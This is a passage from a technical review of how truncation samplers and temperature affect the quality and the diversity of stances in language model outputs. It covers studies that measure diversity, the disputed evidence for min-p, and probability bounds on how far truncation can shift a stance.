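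The effective number has two weaknesses. First, an N of 2 can come from an even split between two stances, or from 85% of answers taking one stance and 2.5% taking each of six others. The share of the most common stance distinguishes these cases, so a study should report it alongside N. Second, N depends on the labels. Suppose four answers each take a different position on the death penalty: abolish it, keep it, keep it only for mass murder, or hold a referendum. With a separate label for each position, N is 4. With only "yes", "no" and "other", the two "keep" answers share a label and N falls to 2.8. Values of N at different thresholds can therefore be compared safely only if the labels stay the same.

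### Tevet and Berant's tests of form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity measures detect differences in content or only in form. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

For the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to the same context, making them as different in content and structure as they could. Each worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. In one example, a latecomer asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The varied responses ranged from nearly everything to nothing, while the rephrased set gave five versions of "not much". The researchers then found the cut-off on each measure that best separated the varied sets from the rephrased ones. Each task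 had 100 sets of each type, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings did much better than n-gram counts here, but their scores partly reflected differences in wording. Tevet and Berant later built a larger collection, McDiv, and selected a subset in which distinct-n carried no information about content. Every neural measure did substantially worse on that subset.

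Their decoding test is directly relevant to samplers. The researchers generated sets of responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and calculated how consistently each measure rose with temperature, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order matches perfectly. The correlations for distinct-n were 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 on the three tasks, and those for human ratings of diversity were lower, at 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. On the three-word prompts, they also varied the truncation threshold, with p from 0.1 to 1.0 and k from 1 to 30,000, but compared only automatic measures. Distinct-n had a correlation of 0.84 with p and 0.61 with k, while sentence embeddings had correlations of 0.63 with p and 0.51 with k.

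Tevet and Berant conclude that these settings mostly change form rather than content. The result is indirect evidence for the hypothesis that a wider threshold mainly adds variety in wording. A rank correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much it rises. Human ratings are also noisier than word counts, which would lower their correlation even if content changed as much as form. The ratings did rise with temperature, so readers noticed some difference. The models are from around 2019, and none of the tasks asked for a position on a contested question.

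Some of that rise may have come from damaged text. One of the published story endings, generated at a temperature of 1.1, is ungrammatical nonsense about a co-worker and a fire. In 2026 Khoriaty and colleagues reused the tests to assess a new measure, based on how improbable each response is to a model that has been given the others. Before they added a correction for incoherence, the measure correlated at about 0.93 with temperature on two of the tasks, as well as or better than any of the older measures. Random tokens would also score highly on the uncorrected version. Tracking temperature well therefore doesn't prove that a measure detects meaningful variety, and Khoriaty and colleagues included the decoding test only for completeness.

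They also found that the responses crowdworkers chose to rephrase for the low-diversity sets were often specific, dramatic endings, which a model assigns lower probability than ordinary ones. A measure based on these probabilities can therefore reflect a set's subject instead of its diversity. This matters less for sentence embeddings, but it is a reason not to treat the McDiv labels as a perfect standard.

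### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known recent claim that models repeat themselves is based on embedding similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main results cover 25 models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

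Jiang and colleagues then switched to min-p sampling with m = 0.1 and a temperature of 2. According to the text of the current version, 81% of response pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.7, and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. They took this as a sign that changing the sampler is not enough and called for more general solutions in training.

The chart's caption describes these figures as averages for each request, not values for individual pairs. If the caption is right, the figures are directly comparable with those for top-p, and the share above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61.2%. The drop can't be attributed to min-p, because the temperature also doubled. It also doesn't show that the models expressed a wider range of ideas, since embeddings respond to wording as well as ideas.

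### What similar answers have in common

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers set too low a baseline for similarity. Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

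The researchers built this baseline in two ways, using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. First, a program clustered the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different clusters. Second, Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of 100 answers to each of 15 requests. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by clustering and 0.70 by labels, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same point. Given one pair with the same idea and one with different ideas, the pair with the same idea would typically have the higher similarity only 73% of the time.

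The baseline explains much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured, but not all of it. If the 61.2% refers to pairs, their pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. If it refers to averages for each request, the matching figures are 11 of 50 requests by clustering and 1 of 15 by labels, and the baseline explains less of the similarity. Neither research group has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them.

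Average similarity can also hide a minority stance. If nine of ten answers agree and have a similarity of 0.85 with one another, and the tenth disagrees and has a similarity of 0.65 with each of them, the mean over all 45 pairs is 0.81. Ten mild rephrasings of a single view would have the same mean if every pair had a similarity of 0.81.

Labels can add detail to a description based on clusters. For the request for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models, and Claude Fable 5 labelled nearly all of them by what they compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, with a long tail of rarer images. The effective number of images was 6.23.

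Much of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Only 132 of the 750 answers did this, all from five models, but 26 of the 37 images appeared only in those answers. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86. Counting every view that a balanced overview mentions would inflate the variety of moral answers in the same way.

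Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the request would increase diversity, using five alternative prompts on 12 topics with the same 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to avoid whatever metaphor most models would choose. All five raised a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread in. The poet prompt raised it by 66% within the average model.

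The idea labels changed less clearly. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, so answers became less concentrated. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which is well within chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to around 40%, which makes the count harder to interpret. An experiment that loosened a truncation threshold could easily produce the same pattern.

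The re-analysis argues that min-p's failure in the test is weak evidence about whether other remedies would work. That evidence is weaker still if min-p never increased diversity, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue from human ratings. The re-analysis does not show that loosening a sampler would diversify ideas, and neither study used stance labels or limited itself to moral and political questions.

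### Coverage and validity

Entropy describes how a model's answers spread over the positions it takes, but it gives no credit for reaching any particular position that people hold. Coverage does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define it together with validity. Let O_H be the set of viewpoints that people support and O_M the set that the model produces:

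coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

The vertical bars mean the number of viewpoints in a set. If people hold five positions on a question and a model produces six, four of which match, coverage is 4/5 = 0.8 and validity is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Coverage alone rewards a model for producing as many claims as possible, even absurd ones, because extra claims can't lower the score. Validity falls when the extra claims match nobody's view.

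Both numbers require deduplication, or paraphrases will count as separate viewpoints. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates its own measure with four human suggestions for using a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, make a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing matches three of the four, so its coverage is 0.75. Yang and colleagues deliberately count individual responses. Counting ideas instead would merge the two lasso suggestions and lower coverage to two out of three. Deduplication can change counts substantially. In *DOCKET*, about a dozen real comments on a regulation yield some 78 framings, and removing near-duplicates leaves about 25.

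Yang and colleagues best illustrate why coverage and validity should be considered together, although they studied temperature and creative tasks rather than truncation and stances. They sampled from five open-weight models on several tasks, including one that asked for unusual uses for objects. On that task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage of human ideas from 0.21 to 0.50. Validity, measured roughly as the share of outputs close to at least one human response, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. An equally large group of other people reached a coverage of 0.89 and a validity of 0.90. Since about one in ten of these people's responses also fell outside the reference set, an output that matches no recorded view isn't necessarily nonsense.

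Much work on coverage measures how many viewpoints a single answer includes, not how many appear over repeated samples. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model predicts on a scale of 1 to 5 how well an answer represents each of a group of users. A cluster of like-minded users counts as covered if its average score exceeds 4. The researchers adapted the judge's instructions so that an answer could score well by including a user's view among others. This suits a model that writes balanced overviews, but the score would reveal little about whether a second sample takes a different side.

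Scores of this kind also tend to favour longer texts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which gives each political faction equal weight regardless of size, acknowledges that length could inflate its coverage score. A looser threshold can change answer length, so a comparison between thresholds should control for it. An answer can also be cautious in tone and still cover few viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which answers that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

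Coverage also ignores frequency. A model that supports executions once in a thousand answers covers that view, though most users would never see it. Studies that compare frequencies can understate the loss of a less common view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group whose members choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that gives them 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose. Reporting each stance's probability alongside coverage avoids both problems.

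### Errors in labelling and the number of samples

Even an accurate judge can make a study report a minority stance that doesn't exist. Suppose a model judge labels 200 answers about executions, all of which oppose them, and mistakes 2% for support. The study then reports four supporting answers when there are none. If four of the 200 answers do support executions and the judge catches 90% of them, with the same 2% error on the rest, the study reports seven or eight, and about half of those labels are wrong.

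A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the observed share is 3.76%, and the correction gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, the true value. But the judge's error rates may change with the threshold. If a looser setting garbled a tenth of the answers and the judge read a fifth of those as support for executions, it would falsely add two percentage points to the observed share. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of the labels from each setting. Wu and Bodhwani add that such checks matter most for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, which are often the ones researchers studying minority views want to find.

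Published checks suggest that models can label reliably when the categories are clear. Human annotators accepted 98.2% of a sample of 398 opinions that Yao's program extracted. In the metaphor study, a second instance of the labelling model, working without the list of labels, reached a compatible answer for 100 of 100 new responses and 96 of 100 older ones. However, two instances of one model may make the same mistakes, and it is easier to decide whether a text compares time to a river than whether a hedged paragraph supports the death penalty.

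Sample size sets another limit. The chance of seeing a stance with probability q at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 1%, a sample of 50 answers will miss the stance about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 300. If the stance appears in none of the 50 answers, its true rate could still be nearly 6%. The Artificial Hivemind study used 50 samples per prompt, which is enough to reveal a dominant view but not to rule out a minority view that appears in a few per cent of answers. To compare two thresholds, a researcher needs even more answers, about 1,100 at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level.

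The number of different stances also tends to grow with the number of answers, because each extra answer is another chance to find a rare stance. To correct for this, Yao drew equally large random subsets from each condition, counted the categories and averaged over 30 repetitions, a technique from ecology called rarefaction. Yao also randomly split the answers from a single condition into two halves and compared them. About 30% of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other, even though both halves came from the same models, questions and settings. If 30% of opinions are new after a threshold is loosened, the difference may therefore be only sampling noise.

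## Reported trade-offs between quality and diversity

Claims that one truncation rule is better than another usually rest on scores for the quality and variety of the answers. A looser setting tends to make answers more varied and, past some point, worse. A quality–diversity frontier shows the best combinations of quality and variety that a rule can reach.

A researcher draws a frontier by varying the truncation rule's setting. With nucleus sampling, they might generate a few hundred answers at each of several values of p, score each batch for quality and diversity, and plot it as one point. A point is on the frontier if no other point is higher on one score without being lower on the other. Suppose p = 0.5 gives a quality of 8 and a diversity of 2, p = 0.9 gives 7 and 5, and p = 1 gives 4 and 7. All three are on the frontier because each gain in diversity comes with a loss of quality. If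 top-k with k = 50 gives 6 and 4, it is off the frontier because p = 0.9 is higher on both scores.

Comparing only one setting of each rule can make an effect of the setting look like an effect of the rule. Someone who compared only k = 50 with p = 0.5 would conclude that top-k sacrifices some quality for diversity, and would miss that a higher p gives more of both than k = 50 does.

### The 2020 comparison

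Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of each of 48 texts and had it add 30 tokens to each, using five settings each of temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality", and the researchers turned the ratings into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons.

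The researchers measured diversity as the entropy H of the distribution over whole continuations. Stance entropy uses the same formula, but here each outcome is an exact text, so two paraphrases count as different outcomes, just as two opposite opinions do. The researchers combined H with average quality Q in a single objective, Q + λH, where λ represents how much diversity matters for the task. It might be near zero for translation and would be higher for a chatbot.

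In a 2020 study of GPT-2, nucleus, top-k and temperature sampling produced text of about equal quality at high entropy. At low entropy, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Sampling from the full distribution gave the highest entropy and the worst text. Agreement between raters was weak (0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the study could have missed small differences.

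### What the min-p paper reported

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of its benchmarks measured accuracy. These are the percentages of correct answers that Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, gave on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

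| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p's lead is largest at temperature 1.5, where its own accuracy has fallen by about half. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, min-p scored 26.3% at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so min-p probably did better there because the model still gave readable answers.

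Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the frontier between accuracy and diversity on the GSM8K problems, using 20 settings of each rule. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and accuracy was based on the majority answer. To measure diversity, the researchers embedded the correct solutions and estimated an entropy from the spread of the embeddings. Min-p had higher accuracy at a given level of diversity.

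However, correct solutions to a problem all end in the same number, so they can differ in reasoning or wording but not in conclusion. The researchers deliberately excluded wrong solutions because those would add unwanted variety. That makes sense in mathematics, but on a moral question, keeping only answers that reach one conclusion would remove the differences needed to study stances.

In the first test of creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compared a small chat model's writing under various samplers with its writing under plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p won 56.5% of the time at its best setting, which used a temperature of 1.5.

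Nguyen and colleagues then ran a human evaluation, in which 54 regular chatbot users remained after attention checks. Participants read stories that Llama 3 70B had written in reply to "Write me a creative story?", in sets of three for each combination of rule, setting and temperature. They rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, which the study described as how different the three stories felt from each other. But the diversity scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", so a participant could reasonably give a dull set a low score even if its stories differed. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better than top-p for both quality and diversity.

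### The 2025 re-analysis

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the original paper had left out a third of the raw ratings, those for plain sampling. At temperature 1 and the looser settings, the average diversity ratings were 7.74 for min-p, 7.66 for plain sampling and 7.04 for top-p. Including plain sampling removes most of min-p's advantage at that temperature. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores to their table.

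The re-analysis also disputes the original paper's statistical test, which pooled the ratings from all settings and found min-p significantly better than top-p. The pool included top-p at 0.1, which nearly always keeps only the most likely token. The sets of stories generated at that setting averaged 2.4 or less for diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the looser settings, comparing min-p's quality and diversity ratings with those of each alternative method at three temperatures. Five tests were significant at the usual 5% level, but with 12 tests at least one false positive is likely. After a standard correction for this, none of the six diversity comparisons was significant, and the only significant quality result was that min-p scored higher than plain sampling at temperature 3.

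Min-p's average rating was still higher in all 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were too noisy to be conclusive. The deeper problem is that every participant read the same three stories. Another three from the same sampler might have scored differently, and adding participants would not have fixed this.

Another objection is that the methods were tuned unequally. In the writing test judged by a model, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings of min-p as of top-p, and about ten times as many as of plain sampling. Trying more settings raises the best score by luck alone. Min-p's lead over top-p at temperature 1 was less than 2 points, while the margin of error on each win rate was about 3.7 points.

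Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures and with six settings each of top-k, top-p and min-p. For each rule, they drew the same number of settings at random and recorded the best score, then averaged over 150 repetitions. In a companion post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. In a second run with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two models.

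This sweep compared the highest accuracy each rule could reach. Mathematics scores usually peak at low temperatures, where truncation has little effect, so the sweep is weaker evidence about which rule works best at a high temperature. It did not measure diversity.

### The reply and the second human study

In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend their comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users typically pick a temperature and keep it. They also point to other developers who reproduced their benchmark results. Schaeffer says that Nguyen's team posted a public comment acknowledging some of the changes to the paper, but he considers the comment misleading and incomplete.

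They responded mainly with a new human study. They said the software used in the first study had truncated before applying temperature, which made the truncation rules look more alike. This conflicts with Roush and colleagues, who list the same package, Hugging Face Transformers, among those that apply temperature first. The order can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because plain sampling truncates nothing, yet its average quality rating at temperature 2 was about 7.8 in the first study and between 1.0 and 1.3 in the second. The new study also told participants to penalise incoherence, after those in the first had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a nearly nonsensical passage about an ice cave.

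At temperature 3, min-p with m = 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, and top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2. At temperature 1, min-p scored 7.6, top-p 6.7, and plain sampling 7.4. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's clear wins all come at settings where it scores lower than it would with a lower temperature or stricter truncation. Someone who simply wanted the best stories would have no reason to use those settings.

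Min-p's diversity rating at temperature 2 with m = 0.05 matters a good deal to that argument. The published table gives it as 7.80, the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the raw data. If they are right, the highest rating is 7.10, for min-p at a tighter setting, and top-p's 6.97 at the same temperature is within the margin of error.

The diversity ratings in this second study have a more basic flaw. Participants read one complete story per setting instead of three, so they couldn't judge how much a sampler's stories differed from one another. Their ratings probably reflect how inventive the story seemed, or how good it was. Where quality fell to about 1, rated diversity did too, even though random strings of words differ greatly from one another.

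Developers of newer rules have continued to report gains over min-p, mostly in the quality of individual answers. A model can score well on this even if it gives the same good answer every time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge three small models and report that Top-H outperformed min-p by up to 25.6% on creative-writing benchmarks, though they tested only one setting each of min-p and top-p. Ding and colleagues scored Min-k by its accuracy on reasoning problems, a model judge's comparisons of its answers with those from greedy decoding, and the preferences of four human raters.

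### Twenty-nine models in November 2026

In the broadest test so far, Roush and colleagues ran 29 instruction-tuned open-weight models of 1 to 122 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, long-form writing and reading tasks. Nguyen, Roush and Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both this study and the min-p paper. The best-performing rule was top-nσ, which another group invented.

At a temperature of 1, the truncation rules performed similarly on most tasks. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed 33% to 37% of 100 real software issues, whichever sampler they used. In a long-form writing test, 90% to 93% of texts under each truncation rule did not end in a loop, and a model judge found them coherent throughout. However, top-nσ scored about three points higher than top-p on questions about long documents, and top-k did worse than the other rules on long structured output such as tables.

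The number of tokens that each rule kept helps to explain why the results were so similar. Roush and colleagues counted them at every step while ten of the models wrote the first 2,048 tokens of a novel. The table gives the medians, along with the judge's scores out of 10 for the opening of each text:

| Rule and setting | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 1.5 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Steps with only one token, T = 1 | Opening quality, T = 1 | Opening quality, T = 2 |
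|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 46% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 | 62% | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 93% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 59% | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 0% | 5.2 | 2.0 |

At temperature 1, every adaptive rule kept a median of one or two tokens per step. Min-p kept only one token at 59% of steps, so two answers to the same prompt could diverge only at the other 41%.

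Some sets were much larger than the medians. Top-p kept 73 tokens on average at temperature 1, because it kept many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps. The counts may also be lower than in ordinary use. The researchers forced the models to keep writing for 16,000 tokens, and at temperature 1 nearly all the texts under the adaptive rules ended in loops. Once a model starts repeating itself, it gives the next word a very high probability. In shorter answers, more steps may leave more than one token to choose from.

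At temperature 2, top-p kept about 90,000 tokens at a typical step, most of a modern model's vocabulary, and the output was nonsense from the first paragraph. Coding agents using top-p resolved none of the 100 issues, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. Agents using min-p resolved 16, those using P-less 50 and those using top-nσ 51. In the writing test, 1% of texts were healthy with top-p, 69% with min-p and 93% with top-nσ.

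Google's Gemma-4-31B was an exception among the coding agents. At temperature 1.5, it resolved about half the issues whichever truncation rule was used. Top-p still kept a median of one token at that temperature, possibly because the model's design limits how large its logits can get.

When Roush and colleagues fixed the candidate set before raising the temperature, Top-H, min-p and P-less scored between 4.1 and 4.6 for quality at temperatures up to 3. With the default order, which applies temperature first, their scores fell to about 1. The drop therefore came from the extra tokens that high temperature let in, while evening out the probabilities of plausible tokens did little harm. Top-p recovered only partly, from 1.0 to 2.7 at temperature 2, because its candidate sets already included unlikely tokens at temperature 1.

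Across 133 combinations of truncation setting and temperature, quality tended to fall as the typical number of tokens kept rose, whichever truncation rule was used (rank correlation −0.77). No combination that kept more than about 100 tokens per step produced usable text. In practice, this limits how far a researcher can loosen a threshold to find unusual opinions.

These results give some support to both sides of the min-p dispute. The results at temperature 1 fit the view of Schaeffer and colleagues that the common rules are nearly interchangeable at ordinary settings. But at temperature 1.5, min-p produced healthy texts 95% of the time, slightly more than at temperature 1, while top-p's share fell from 92% to 23%. Min-p's advantage did not come with worse writing on that test, but it did come with worse structured output, where its score fell from 28.5% to 23.9%.

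Min-p would have a better trade-off between quality and diversity than top-p on such writing tasks if answers at temperature 1.5 are also more varied. Roush and colleagues did not measure how much the answers to a prompt differ, so they can't show this. Their quality scores for the stories and other long texts also come from models rather than human raters, although scores from a second judge model, made by another developer, were largely consistent with those from the first.

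### What these studies counted as diversity

| Study | Texts | What "diversity" meant | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30-token continuations | Entropy over exact texts | Wording |
| Nguyen and colleagues, mathematics | Correct solutions to school problems | Spread of embeddings | Embeddings |
| Nguyen and colleagues, first human study | Three stories per setting | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Rated variety |
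| Nguyen and colleagues, second human study | One story per setting | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Rated variety, but of a single text |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | The same stories, and new mathematics runs | The same ratings; accuracy only in mathematics | Rated variety |
| Roush and colleagues | Code, long texts, mathematics | Not measured | None |

None of these studies counted stances, and none of their tasks asked for a position on a contested question. A better frontier on such tasks does not imply more viewpoints, and the entropy measure shows why. If every text takes exactly one stance, the entropy of the texts splits into two parts:

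H(text) = H(stance) + H(text | stance)

The first part is stance entropy. The second is the average entropy of the texts within each stance, which covers wording, reasons and anything else that can vary without changing the stance.

Suppose rule A produces answers about the death penalty that are 95% against and 5% in favour, with 20 nats of variety within each stance and 20.2 nats in total. Rule B produces only answers against, with 25 nats of variety. If raters like both sets of answers equally, rule B scores better on a quality–diversity plot, although it has lost the minority view.

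The second part is usually far larger than the first. For one prompt used by Zhang and colleagues, 99.5% of unrestricted continuations had a log-probability below −58. Entropy is the average negative log-probability, so it was at least 57 nats for a text of only 30 tokens. An even split between two stances contributes 0.69 nats, about 1% of that. A change in the balance of opinion would barely change the total, and a modest change in phrasing could easily outweigh it.

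Quality scores can also penalize minority views. In mathematics, a solution that reaches a different answer is wrong, and a rule that prevents it should score higher. A rater or model judge may likewise mark down an unpopular moral position as a poor response. A sampler that produced more of these positions could then score lower on quality, even if every answer was coherent.

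## What a wider threshold can and cannot do to the probability of a stance

Scores for quality and diversity can't show whether a wider threshold brings out new positions, but probability theory settles part of the question before anyone runs an experiment. The argument that a wider threshold has only limited power goes as follows:

1. The probability of a stance is the total probability of all the answers that express it.
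2. Truncation never changes the odds between two tokens that it keeps.
3. Widening the threshold at a fixed temperature puts tokens back at the odds the model gave them. Once every token is back, the sampler is drawing from the model's own full distribution.
4. A wider threshold can therefore restore a stance that a narrower one suppressed, but as the threshold widens, the stance's probability approaches the level the model gave it.

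If a model gives support for executions a probability of 5%, removing the threshold leaves it at 5%. If the model gives it one chance in 10,000, a user would need about 30,000 answers sampled without a threshold for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This reasoning doesn't establish how much of a stance's probability ordinary settings remove, or what happens to that probability at settings between the ordinary ones and no threshold.

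### From tokens to stances

The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Stance probability adds up these products:

P(s) = Σ P(y), summed over every answer y that takes stance s

Under a truncation rule, an answer survives only if the rule keeps every one of its tokens. Rescaling at each step then raises the probability of the survivors:

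P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the total probability of the candidate set at step t. Truncation lowers the probability of a stance by deleting some of the answers that express it, and raises that probability by making the remaining ones more likely. Widening the threshold restores deleted answers and makes those that had survived less likely.

In the death-penalty example, suppose for now that the word "justified" alone decides whether the answer supports executions. The probability of a supportive answer then jumps from zero to 5.2% when the threshold is wide enough to admit that word, and falls to 5.0% as wider settings also admit "sometimes" and the junk.

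Hewitt and colleagues measure this trade-off with a weighted sum of the probability of real language that a rule discards and the probability it leaves on tokens that don't belong. If the five words are the real language at this step, k = 3 discards 7% of it and k = 5 discards none. Removing the threshold recovers no more words than k = 5, and 2% of draws are then tokens that don't belong.

Even at its peak probability of 5.2%, the stance has only about a 41% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers, so most users who generate ten answers won't see it. A user would need about 56 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

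### A bound on how far truncation can move a stance

In real answers, nobody knows in advance which words decide the stance, but total variation still limits how much truncation can change the stance's probability. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines total variation as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "This answer supports executions" is an event, so the limit applies to that stance and to every other.

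At a single step, the total variation distance between the truncated and full distributions is exactly the discarded probability, 1 − Z. The removed tokens lose that much in total, and the remaining tokens gain the same amount. With k = 3 in the example, the discarded probability is 0.09, so no set of next tokens can gain or lose more than nine percentage points.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, extend this to whole answers by imagining two samplers that write side by side. Applied to one unrestricted and one truncated sampler, the procedure starts each step with a draw from the full distribution. If the truncation rule keeps the token, both samplers write it. Otherwise the unrestricted sampler writes it, the truncated one draws a replacement from its candidate set, and the two continue separately. Each sampler on its own still follows its usual probabilities.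 Since the answers are identical until they part, they can take different stances only if they part. This gives the bound:

|P′(s) − P(s)| ≤ D, where D = 1 − E[Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ]

E means the average over answers from the truncated sampler. D is the chance that an unrestricted answer contains at least one token that the rule would have removed. It is never larger than the expected sum of the discarded probabilities over the answer:

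D ≤ E[(1 − Z₁) + (1 − Z₂) + … + (1 − Zₙ)]

To compare a narrower threshold with a wider one, each Z becomes the ratio of the narrower set's probability to the wider set's.

The sum gives only an upper limit because, as Price and colleagues point out, total variation over a text doesn't split into a term for each token. KL divergence, a more common measure, does split that way, but it can become infinite when truncation prevents one sampler from producing a text that the other can produce.

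The bound is tight when the tokens that a wider threshold admits are the ones that express the stance. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 admits only "justified", and the stance gains exactly the 5.2 points that the bound allows (1 − 0.91/0.96). Khanbayov and Kurban prove that D equals the total variation whenever one setting is never wider than the other, as with two values of p in nucleus sampling. The probability that an answer contains only tokens that the narrower setting keeps therefore changes by the full amount, but this event concerns vocabulary and may have little to do with opinion.

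The bound soon becomes useless as an answer gets longer. If a rule discards 2% of the probability at every step, the sum reaches 100% after 50 tokens, and D is 98% after 200. The probability of a stance could then go from almost 0 to almost 100% without exceeding the bound. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that guaranteeing a change of less than 10 points over 1,024 tokens requires the probabilities kept by two settings to differ by an average of only about 0.01% per step.

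Their measurements come from mathematics and science questions, so they are only indirect evidence about stances. On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, D between min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 was 0.72 over 256 tokens and 0.945 over 1,024. Even raising top-p from 0.98 to 0.99 gave a D of 0.44. Answer accuracy hardly changed. Across eight pairs of settings, it differed by at most 2.4% of D, or about one percentage point for the two top-p settings.

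The side-by-side procedure shows how texts can differ so often while outcomes barely move. The change in a stance is exactly:

P′(s) − P(s) = D × (share of s among truncated answers that parted − share of s among their unrestricted partners)

If D is 0.98 and the two shares are 6% and 5%, nearly every pair of texts differs, but the probability of the stance changes by only about one percentage point. In one of Khanbayov and Kurban's examples, the two texts diverge at the ninth token, but both reach the correct answer.

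That outcome is especially likely in mathematics, because different lines of reasoning lead to the same correct number. The texts in the school mathematics test also ran on until they reached the length limit, so some of them may have diverged only after giving the answer. On a contested question, the two continuations could reach different verdicts. A researcher can calculate D by recording the kept probabilities during a run. If D is small, the change of threshold can't have changed the probability of any stance much. If it is large, the researcher has to label the answers to find out whether the stances shifted.

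### Temperature and truncation together

Raising the temperature changes these limits because it alters the odds between tokens, so it can lift a stance above the probability the model gave it. At a temperature of 2, the odds of "wrong" against "justified" fall from 12 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. But without truncation, junk tokens have most of the probability and "justified" drops to 2.7%. If the sampler applies min-p at 0.1 after the temperature, only the five words remain and "justified" rises to 11.7%.

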